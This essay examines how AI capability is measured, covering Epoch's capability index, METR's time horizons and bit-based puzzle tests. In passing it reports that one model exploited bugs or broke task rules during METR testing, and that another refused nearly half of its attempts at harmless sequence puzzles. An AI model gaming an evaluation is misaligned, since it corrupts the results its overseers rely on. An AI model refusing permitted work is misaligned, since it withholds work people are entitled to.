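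### Where the equal steps come from

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that even the equal steps are doubtful, because they come from the assumed curve. On the S-curve, rising from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times the gain in capability that rising from 50% to 60% does. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains are equal. The S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, so there is little reason in the scores to prefer either. Test publishers also assume a shape when they fit IQs to a bell curve.

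Lewis doesn't think swapping one common curve for another would change the broad picture much. The larger worry is that Epoch uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, whether it tests chess, science or programming. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, we could replace every capability *C* with 10^*C*, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores, but steady progress would become exponential. Without a shared curve, we can infer little more from the scores than the order of the models.

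One might reply that the best scale is the one on which all the curves look alike, and that most benchmarks do look roughly S-shaped on Epoch's index. This would rule out many strange scales. But it would not settle the choice between steady and exponential progress. If we write *S* for e^*C* and *T* for e^*D*, Epoch's equation becomes

score = *S*^*α* / (*S*^*α* + *T*^*α*),

which is Bradley and Terry's formula with an exponent. All benchmarks share this shape too, and whenever *C* rises steadily, *S* rises exponentially. The two versions fit any set of scores equally well.

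The order of the models is better supported than the distances between them. *Messier* (2026), a large collection of test results for AI agents, produced a ranking of 74 models that correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from other benchmarks, and its values correlated at 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. This correlation cannot show that the distances are also right, because even the models' plain ranks, which leave out the distances, correlate with ECI values at about 0.97, according to Lewis.

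Lewis's other main point is that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that every model passes or every model fails is useless for comparing them, so test-makers aim for questions that some models get right and others get wrong. If progress slowed and test-makers responded with tests that detected ever smaller differences, scores would keep climbing from test to test much as before. Epoch's equation can correct for this because it estimates each benchmark's slope, but the correction works only if all the benchmarks share one curve.

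This problem would exist even if no AI company trained its models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing benchmarks companies publicise with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference could have been due to chance.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

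The index appears to show that AI progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at the date that gave the best fit, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

The estimates are quite uncertain. Epoch's 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch also didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better than two lines. Ho and colleagues found a similar break, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, but when they ran their method on simulated data with no speed-up, they still detected one 38% of the time.

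In a newer analysis, Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, from other models. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Lewis suspects that the choice of tests explains part of this speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If reasoning models improved most at these tasks, their scores could rise faster than their general ability. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is consistent with this explanation. He also notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, shows no speed-up.

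This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Epoch's equation allows for steeper benchmarks, so steepness alone would not create a false speed-up. One benchmark without a speed-up also proves little. Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, and the average rate of progress hardly changed. But this doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because a random selection still contains the shift towards reasoning. A better test would score each AI model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the speed-up would shrink only mildly under that test.

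OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, ranks above GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that the company released two months later, and that order does not depend on the scale. The finding that progress became almost twice as fast does depend on it, because the factor of 1.85 is measured in index points. The record in April 2024 stood at about 127. If we divide every gain above 127 by 1.85, all the models keep their places and the record rises at 8.3 points a year throughout. Epoch's scale is more natural, though, because on the rescaled version every benchmark's curve would change steepness at 127, which would be an odd coincidence. Reasoning models probably did bring unusually fast gains on the kinds of problem that recent benchmarks contain.

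### How temperature got a true scale

Thermometers once had the same problem. Early makers marked where the liquid stood in freezing and boiling water and divided the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers made with different liquids therefore agreed at 0 and 100, but they differed in between. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, quotes nineteenth-century figures in which a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees when an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly would have required a thermometer already known to be right.

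Physicists solved this in stages. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them differently. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the ideal heat engine to define temperature independently of any particular liquid or gas. His experiments with James Joule showed that air thermometers came close to this scale. The earlier scales were uneven, but physicists could still use them to develop a better one.

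Lewis, who draws the comparison, thinks AI could in principle develop in the same way. Researchers can run a model thousands of times, reset it and remove parts of it, none of which psychologists can do with people. But several things are still missing.

The index lacks fixed points like the boiling point of water, which is the same (at a given pressure) whatever thermometers people use. Its two anchors are commercial products, and Epoch says that it may revisit them. The index would also need a check like Regnault's, to confirm that indexes built from very different kinds of tests, with different assumed curves, agree about the size of the steps. For example, they would all have to show that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

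Most of all, AI lacks an equivalent of the heat engine, a law that ties capability to a quantity with a true zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch does not tie its index to any outside quantity. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

Computing power is one candidate for the outside quantity. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. "Sixfold" is clear here because computations can be counted and the comparison needs only two models of equal capability, but it is a multiple of the computation needed, not of capability. Computation could define multiples of capability, as heat did for temperature, only if a given ratio of computation corresponded to a fixed ratio of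 capability, whatever the training method. By the same estimate, this is far from true, because the same amount of computation produces a better model every year.

There may also be no single quantity to measure. Sound thermometers agree about which of two bodies is hotter, but benchmarks do not always agree about which of two models is more capable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If such reversals persist, researchers might find a true scale for programming ability and another for mathematics, but none for general capability.

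## Does a machine that finishes tasks twice as long have twice the capability?

A machine that finishes tasks twice as long does not necessarily have twice the capability. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the time people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A four-hour horizon is a true doubling of a two-hour horizon, but the model's capability is doubled only if capability rises in proportion to the time that tasks take people, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

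### From stopwatch to horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that they earn extra for speed or success and fail if they run past eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages them by ratio. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is twice one and half of four. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

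The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-curve to the results. If *t* is the task's human time, *h* the model's horizon and *β* the slope of the curve, then

chance of success = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)) = *h*^*β* / (*h*^*β* + *t*^*β*).

This has the same form as Epoch's equation, with human time in place of a difficulty inferred from the AI scores. When a task's length equals the horizon, the chance is 50%. For other tasks the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. Here is what the formula gives for a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1:

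| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

Horizons are measured in hours, so they form a ratio scale with a true zero, at which a model would have no chance at any task. But doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success only if the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.5. So even on a ratio scale, the size of the multiple depends on whether we count hours or odds.

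The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work on its own, as is often assumed. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is about GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always passed roughly a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

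Two separate one-hour tasks also do not add up to a two-hour task in METR's measure. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems takes a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A two-hour task must be one piece of work that nobody can easily split, such as tracking down a fault where each repair exposes another. METR uses hours to label how hard a task is, and a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

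### Seven years of doubling

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

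| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |

Part of the faster growth came from the change of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut the first GPT-4's by 35%, although neither model had changed.

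The top of the range is especially uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated even before Mythos Preview came out. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. It falls to 9 hours if we assume the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The perfect record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so the curve crosses 50% sooner.

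The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could change it, however. This could happen if METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

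Newer models brought another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

A larger update followed on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a set of tasks that included much longer ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time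 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they assessed useful. They graded newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Those grades only rank the models, so there is no doubling time for judgement to compare with the one for software.

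### One version step against all of history

Lewis objects to treating horizons as amounts of capability. The horizon rose by 293 minutes from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and then by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one product update, released less than three months after the previous one, would be a bigger advance than all earlier ones combined.

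The example depends somewhat on which tasks are included. With the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes, and if Opus 4.5's stays near 293, the step shrinks to about 140 minutes. But other examples are easy to find, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its earlier growth. With a doubling time of 89 days, this would happen about four times a year. Adding a constant to every horizon doesn't help, since the steps stay the same size.

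This is possible, but hard to believe as an account of capability. The world's stock of some product could double every three months for a while without contradiction. But most people would say that going from a machine that cannot write a sentence to one that can do half a day's programming was the larger change.

Epoch's index gives a very different picture of the same models. Take the early rule of 5 index points to one doubling of the horizon, and suppose that a model with an index value of 130 has a horizon of 10 minutes and each of its successors gains 5 points:

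| Index value | Gain in points | Horizon | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | | 10 minutes | |
| 135 | 5 | 20 minutes | 10 |
| 140 | 5 | 40 minutes | 20 |
| 145 | 5 | 80 minutes | 40 |
| 150 | 5 | 160 minutes | 80 |

The index values form a straight line on a chart, while the horizons form an exponential curve. Real models roughly follow the rule. GPT-5 is about 24 index points above GPT-4, and its horizon in the January 2026 estimates is about six doublings longer, which is about 4 points per doubling. The choice of axis changes the relative size of the steps. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in index points, but about 30 times as large in minutes, by Lewis's reckoning.

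Lewis also compared METR's horizons with the share of tasks each model passed. Each additional 6 percentage points or so corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so a model that passes 60% of the tasks has about twice the horizon of one that passes 54%. Few teachers would conclude from the same two scores that one pupil was twice as able as another.

### Why the hours explode

Lewis suspects that the exponential curve has more to do with people than with machines. Suppose that the time a person needs for a task follows

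time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

If each additional unit of difficulty makes a task ten times as long, then AI models that improved steadily by one unit a year would be able to finish tasks ten times as long each year. This relationship between difficulty and length is plausible for schoolwork. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who hasn't learned it may need a minute to work it out. A question from a doctoral exam could take the same adult weeks of study, and a mathematics student an hour.

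Psychologists have found that the times people take on tests are usually close to lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. People therefore differ by multiples, with one person taking half as long as the average and another twice as long. METR's data look similar. METR estimates that 80% of attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were around ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, which suggests that a task's length is defined only relative to the person doing it.

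This fits Lewis's account but cannot prove it, because difficulty has no unit of its own. Our definition of difficulty determines how the time a human takes rises with it: exponentially if difficulty is the logarithm of that time, and proportionally if difficulty is the time itself.

One solution is to estimate difficulty from the AI results and then compare it with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* does this for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The difficulty for AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is evidence against treating either every doubling or every additional hour as an equal step. However, the finding depends on an S-curve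 that the statisticians chose, so it has the same problem that Lewis raised about Epoch's index.

One can also read the exponential growth in task length as exponential growth in capability. Perhaps people perceive ability on a compressed scale, as they do loudness, and time is the quantity that matters. Employers pay for labour by the hour. A machine that can be trusted with a month-long project is worth far more to them than one that needs a new instruction every ten minutes, and it matters little to them whether some hidden ability rose by a lot or a little.

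I find this fairly persuasive for deciding what work to hand over, but only if the hours measure real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its testers knew about as much of the background as a new employee would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, or from real tasks that nobody could have finished. If the ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be the same. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that is right, the rate of growth does not carry over from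 METR's tasks to office work either.

### Counting in money

Money also has a true zero, so the cost of reaching a given performance can be compared across years as a multiple. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If reaching a certain score on a set of questions costs $13 today, it should cost about $1 in a year. Like the yearly fall in training computation, this is a sound multiple of cost but not of capability. It can't be calculated when a model reaches a score that no earlier model could reach at any price, because there is no earlier cost to compare.

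We could instead compare what a model costs to complete a task with what a person would charge for it. Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour, so a 12-hour task costs $1,200. An AI model attempts it for $20 and succeeds half the time. It needs two attempts on average, which cost $40, so the programmer costs 30 times as much. If the programmer must also spend an hour checking each attempt, the model's average cost rises to $240, and the programmer costs only five times as much. No number of attempts will be enough for a task that the model fails every time. The multiple also changes whenever wages or chip prices change, even if the model stays the same.

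The number of hours of human work a model saves depends less on prices. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people tried to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight. They progressed 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5, but the multiple could be different on another task.

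Lewis thinks that economic measures are the least bad, since people care directly about wages, jobs and output but not about index points. That seems right, but economic value is a poor guide to ability. In Lewis's own example, the greatest footballers may earn many times as much as an ordinary professional because the winners take most of the prizes, though they do not run ten times as fast or kick the ball ten times as hard. Competition can have the opposite effect and push the price of a very capable model down close to the cost of running it. Value also depends on how many copies there are. If a company runs a million copies of a model, the last one may add almost nothing to the company's income, though it is as capable as the first.

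## Can intelligence be measured in bits, without comparing people or machines?

Intelligence can partly be measured in bits, without comparing people or machines. IQ compares people with each other, the Epoch Capabilities Index compares AI models with each other, and METR's horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks. Algorithmic information theory, which mathematicians founded in the 1960s, can estimate in bits how hard some puzzles are before anyone has tried them. A solver's ability is then the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Because bits have a zero, this scale resembles the ratio scale that intelligence has lacked, but a puzzle with twice as many bits takes vastly more than twice as much searching to solve.

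### Short rules and long searches

The 20 numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288 fill 210 digits in binary, but the rule "start at 1 and keep doubling" describes them in much less space. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. If the shortest program that prints these numbers takes 30 bits, their *K* is 30 bits. Most lists of 20 random numbers have no such rule, so the shortest program has to contain the list itself.

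*K* depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language that runs the programs. A program for one machine can run on another if an interpreter comes with it, so changing machines changes *K* by at most the length of the interpreter. This limit is the same for every sequence, but it could be hundreds of bits, which is large compared with a 30-bit rule. Also, no method can compute *K* for every sequence, because some short programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

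Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, also counts the time a program takes:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps).

If the doubling program runs for about 1,000 (2¹⁰) steps and no other program gives a smaller total, Kt is 30 + 10 = 40. Unlike *K*, Kt is computable, because a program that runs for too long cannot give the smallest value.

Kt measures how long it takes to find a hidden rule by blind search. Levin's method tries all programs in rounds and gives shorter ones more time. In round *k*, a program of length *ℓ* gets 2^(*k* − *ℓ*) steps. The doubling program is 30 bits long and needs 2¹⁰ steps, so it first finishes in round 40. With a suitable way of writing programs, the search takes roughly 2⁴⁰ steps in total by then, or about a trillion. Making the rule one bit longer doubles the search time, and so does doubling the rule's running time.

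A person who notices that each number is twice the previous one does not need a trillion steps, so Kt is an upper limit on a puzzle's difficulty for a solver that can use clues.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter used *K* to turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. In the notation of *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the intelligence of an agent *π* is

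Υ(*π*) = the sum over all environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*).

An environment is any world or game that a computer could simulate, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. *V* is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with every extra bit, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 in these two environments adds 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125 to its score.

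A score of zero would mean that the agent never earns any reward in any environment. No agent scores that low, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. It would need unlimited computation to do this. Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments never give any reward.

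The formula is a poor basis for multiples. If rewards ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the ranking of agents would stay the same, but every ratio between their scores would move closer to 1. The weights also give little credit for doing something hard. A machine that mastered a 20-bit environment in which everyone else earned nothing would gain at most about a millionth of a point. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the weights.

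*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that even the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Suppose an agent only ever presses a red button, and an environment behaves normally as long as the agent presses red but never gives any reward again once it presses anything else. A reference machine can be designed on which this environment has a very short program and so gets most of the weight. On that machine the button-presser scores close to the maximum, while an AIXI designed for another machine can score close to the minimum. A machine can be designed in the same way to favour any behaviour that a program can produce. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of bits to *K*, but the weights can still change enormously because they depend exponentially on *K*.

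The defence that nobody would choose such a contrived machine on purpose requires a method for identifying natural machines, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find such a method had not succeeded. It is also hard to build a test in practice because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

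### From letter series to language models

A more modest approach is to test only whether a solver can find hidden rules. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, in which a solver continues a series of letters. They generated each series with a short program for a very simple computer, and set its difficulty by the length of the shortest program they could find that produced it. They rejected any series that two rules of about equal length would continue differently. After *a, b, b, c, c*, for example, the next letter is *c* if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice.

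The researchers gave the test to people in a format much like an ordinary psychological test, although *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that the main aim was to test other kinds of intelligent system. Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) reports that this line of work was set back sharply in 2003, when it turned out that very simple programs could pass IQ tests.

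The 2026 version, C-test ONE, uses language models as reference machines. A prompt in ordinary English replaces the program. Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its wording, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates. On the original C-test's simple computer, a program for the kings and queens of England would have to spell out every name. A language model has already learned the names in training, so the prompt needs only a few words to specify the list.

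One puzzle begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rule, which is to reverse the name of each month, keep three letters and add a number. The same model then followed the rule several times in a separate context, and its answers had to agree. Next it wrote rival rules that fit the opening terms but continue differently, for instance by not reversing months that end in *e*. Hernández-Orallo's procedure also adds standard rivals, such as repeating the opening terms from the start. A puzzle is ruled out if a rival takes less than about 21 bits more than the true rule, which is roughly what it takes to add an exception. Here the true rule took 128 bits and the simplest rival 160, so five terms were enough to settle the answer.

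The main reference machine, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, then had to certify the puzzle by continuing it for 20 terms. It failed without help. With the 38.4-bit hint "nth month", it produced only four correct terms. With the 39.5-bit hint "Month names reversed", it produced all 20, after 1,792 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the puzzle's difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits. This method lets a weak model certify puzzles that it could never solve alone, because following a rule is easier than discovering it.

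### What the test found

Of 151 puzzles, 107 had a rule that gave consistent results. In 71 of those, the rule had no close rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve AI models, which had three attempts at each puzzle. An attempt succeeded only if it got all of the next five terms right.

| Difficulty in bits | Puzzles | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
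|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67), which is good given that the difficulties came from a model much weaker than most of those tested. One 303-bit puzzle paired the names of snooker balls with numbers that took six steps of arithmetic to produce. Most models continued the colours correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got the numbers right.

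The correlation gives only modest support to Levin's formula in particular. Counting the characters in the original statement of each rule gives a correlation of −0.68, and leaving out the running time gives −0.78. The correlation is also between ranks, so squaring the difficulties would not change it.

The top of the scale is uncertain because only ten puzzles are above 190 bits. Some of the difficulties are probably too high, because the search for hints that need fewer bits stopped early. "Months reversed" would have needed slightly fewer bits than the winning hint in the example, but Qwen3-14B never tried it. Two of the ten hardest puzzles were rated so high mainly because their rules spelled out lists, such as the days of the week, and the six strongest models solved them on most attempts. The measure could also rate some puzzles too low. A cipher keyed on a single word is short to state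 and quick to run, but its output gives almost no clue to the rule. Such a puzzle would have a low Kt, yet no model would solve it. The test contains none of these puzzles because the reference machines could not carry out that kind of calculation.

All the puzzles are sequences, so the test does not cover planning, persuasion or running an experiment. It also counts refusals as failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at first refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the strange strings as attacks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused questions to another model, which answered roughly two-fifths of them, so the score for Fable 5.1 is partly that model's. Leaving out the remaining refusals and other missing answers does not change the correlation.

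A rival test based on the same theory gave very different results. In *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues asked AI models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. The score, from 0 to 1, rewards formulas shorter than the sequence. Answers that merely list the positions of the 1s get a tenth of the weight, and answers that copy the sequence get a hundredth. The researchers' own method scores 1.000 by design. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042, while GPT-5.2 and several other newer models got everything wrong and scored 0.000.

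Multiples of this score mean little when a model as capable as GPT-5.2 scores zero. The ranking of models also depends on the weights. Claude 3.5 found a proper formula for 6% of the sequences and scored 0.033, less than GPT-4.5, which found none and only listed positions. If such lists earned a twentieth of the weight instead of a tenth, Claude 3.5 would lead with 0.030 to GPT-4.5's 0.021. Scores rose considerably when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of ordinary integers, and they attributed the rise to memory. Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for not checking whether another continuation is equally good, and for treating shared knowledge as contamination.

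### Is it a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, since they have an absolute zero and can be added. Describing two unrelated rules together takes about as many bits as the two separate descriptions combined. But this only shows that the description lengths of rules can be added, not the abilities of solvers. A solver's score is just the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and a solver that reaches 200 bits need not be equivalent to two that reach 100.

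Hernández-Orallo also tested whether changing the reference machine changes only the unit of measurement, by repeating the measurements with the smaller Qwen3-8B and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. If only the unit changes, the abilities measured with different machines should be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine, which both start from absolute zero. If the zero changes too, the abilities should be related like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The straight lines relating the machines to each other missed the origin by 7, 1 and 3 bits, all within the margin of error. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs longer descriptions.

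The midpoints of the fitted curves for two of the models give an idea of how well the ratios hold:

| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 bits | 87 bits | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 239 bits | 121 bits | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 bits | 78 bits | 1.9 |

These ratios agree well. Others vary more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranges from 1.5 to 2.1.

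Passing this check is necessary for a ratio scale, but not sufficient. If we square every ability, abilities under Qwen3-8B become about 2.1 times those under Qwen3-14B. They are still proportional and still share a zero, so the squared scale also passes, even though it rates a model with twice the bits as four times as able. The check compares reference machines with each other, so it cannot show which function of bits corresponds to intelligence.

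The common zero is also less impressive than it looks. Two small models score close to zero under every machine, which helps to hold the lines near the origin. Without them the lines still pass near it, but the margins of error are wider. A puzzle also counts for almost nothing if the reference machine can continue it without a hint, as Qwen3-14B did with 15 of the 51. Zero is therefore roughly what a small language model can do unaided, and Qwen3-14B has already learned a great deal from human writing. OLMo-2-7B, one of the two models near zero, can write fluent English, so a score near zero does not mean that a model has no intelligence.

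### Twice the bits or 2¹⁰⁰ times the search

Suppose one AI system reaches 100 bits and its successor reaches 200. The score has doubled, but a blind search for a 200-bit rule takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many steps as a search for a 100-bit rule. Bits and steps both have a true zero, so both multiples are valid. Either could be called the multiple of intelligence, and the theory does not specify which to use.

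One reason to count search steps rather than bits is that steps take time and money, while bits are only the logarithm of the number of steps. A computer 1,000 times as fast lets a blind searcher reach rules only 10 bits longer. If intelligence is what lets a solver avoid searching, the amount of search avoided seems a reasonable measure of it.

But no model carries out this search. Finding a 160-bit rule would take about 10⁴⁸ steps, far beyond any computer, and GPT-5.6 Sol had at most 16,000 tokens for each answer. It finds rules by recognising patterns, while the number of steps describes a hypothetical searcher that cannot do this. The multiple of search also changes greatly with the reference machine. Between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it is about 2⁷³ under Qwen3-14B and 2¹¹⁸ under Qwen3-8B, while the ratio of bits only moves from 1.8 to 2.0.

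On this evidence bits are the better choice, although the mathematics of *K* suggests otherwise. Changing the reference machine should add at most a fixed number of bits, however long the rule. The amount of search would then change by at most a fixed factor, and a ratio such as 1.46 would shrink towards 1 as rules got longer. The evidence doesn't contradict the theorem, because small language models with limited room to work don't meet its conditions, but the factor of 1.46 may not hold beyond the range that Hernández-Orallo tested.

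The choice greatly affects what Son's prediction of machines 10,000 times as smart would require. If ability is measured by the amount of search, a machine 10,000 times as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol needs only 13 bits more than Sol's 160, or about 8%. If it is measured in bits, the machine needs 1.6 million. At Qwen3-14B's typical rate of 1.57 bits per character, it would have to work out a rule about a million characters long, the length of a substantial novel, from examples alone.

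Claims about growth also depend on the unit. If the best AI gained 20 bits every year, progress would be steady in bits, but the equivalent search would grow about a millionfold each year. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing ability in bits with the logarithm of the computing power used to train and run each model. A stable relationship would tie the scale to an outside quantity, as the heat engine did for temperature. No people have taken the test yet, so it cannot be used to express any AI's ability as a multiple of a human's, in bits or in search.

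## What can a scale built on people say about abilities beyond the best human?

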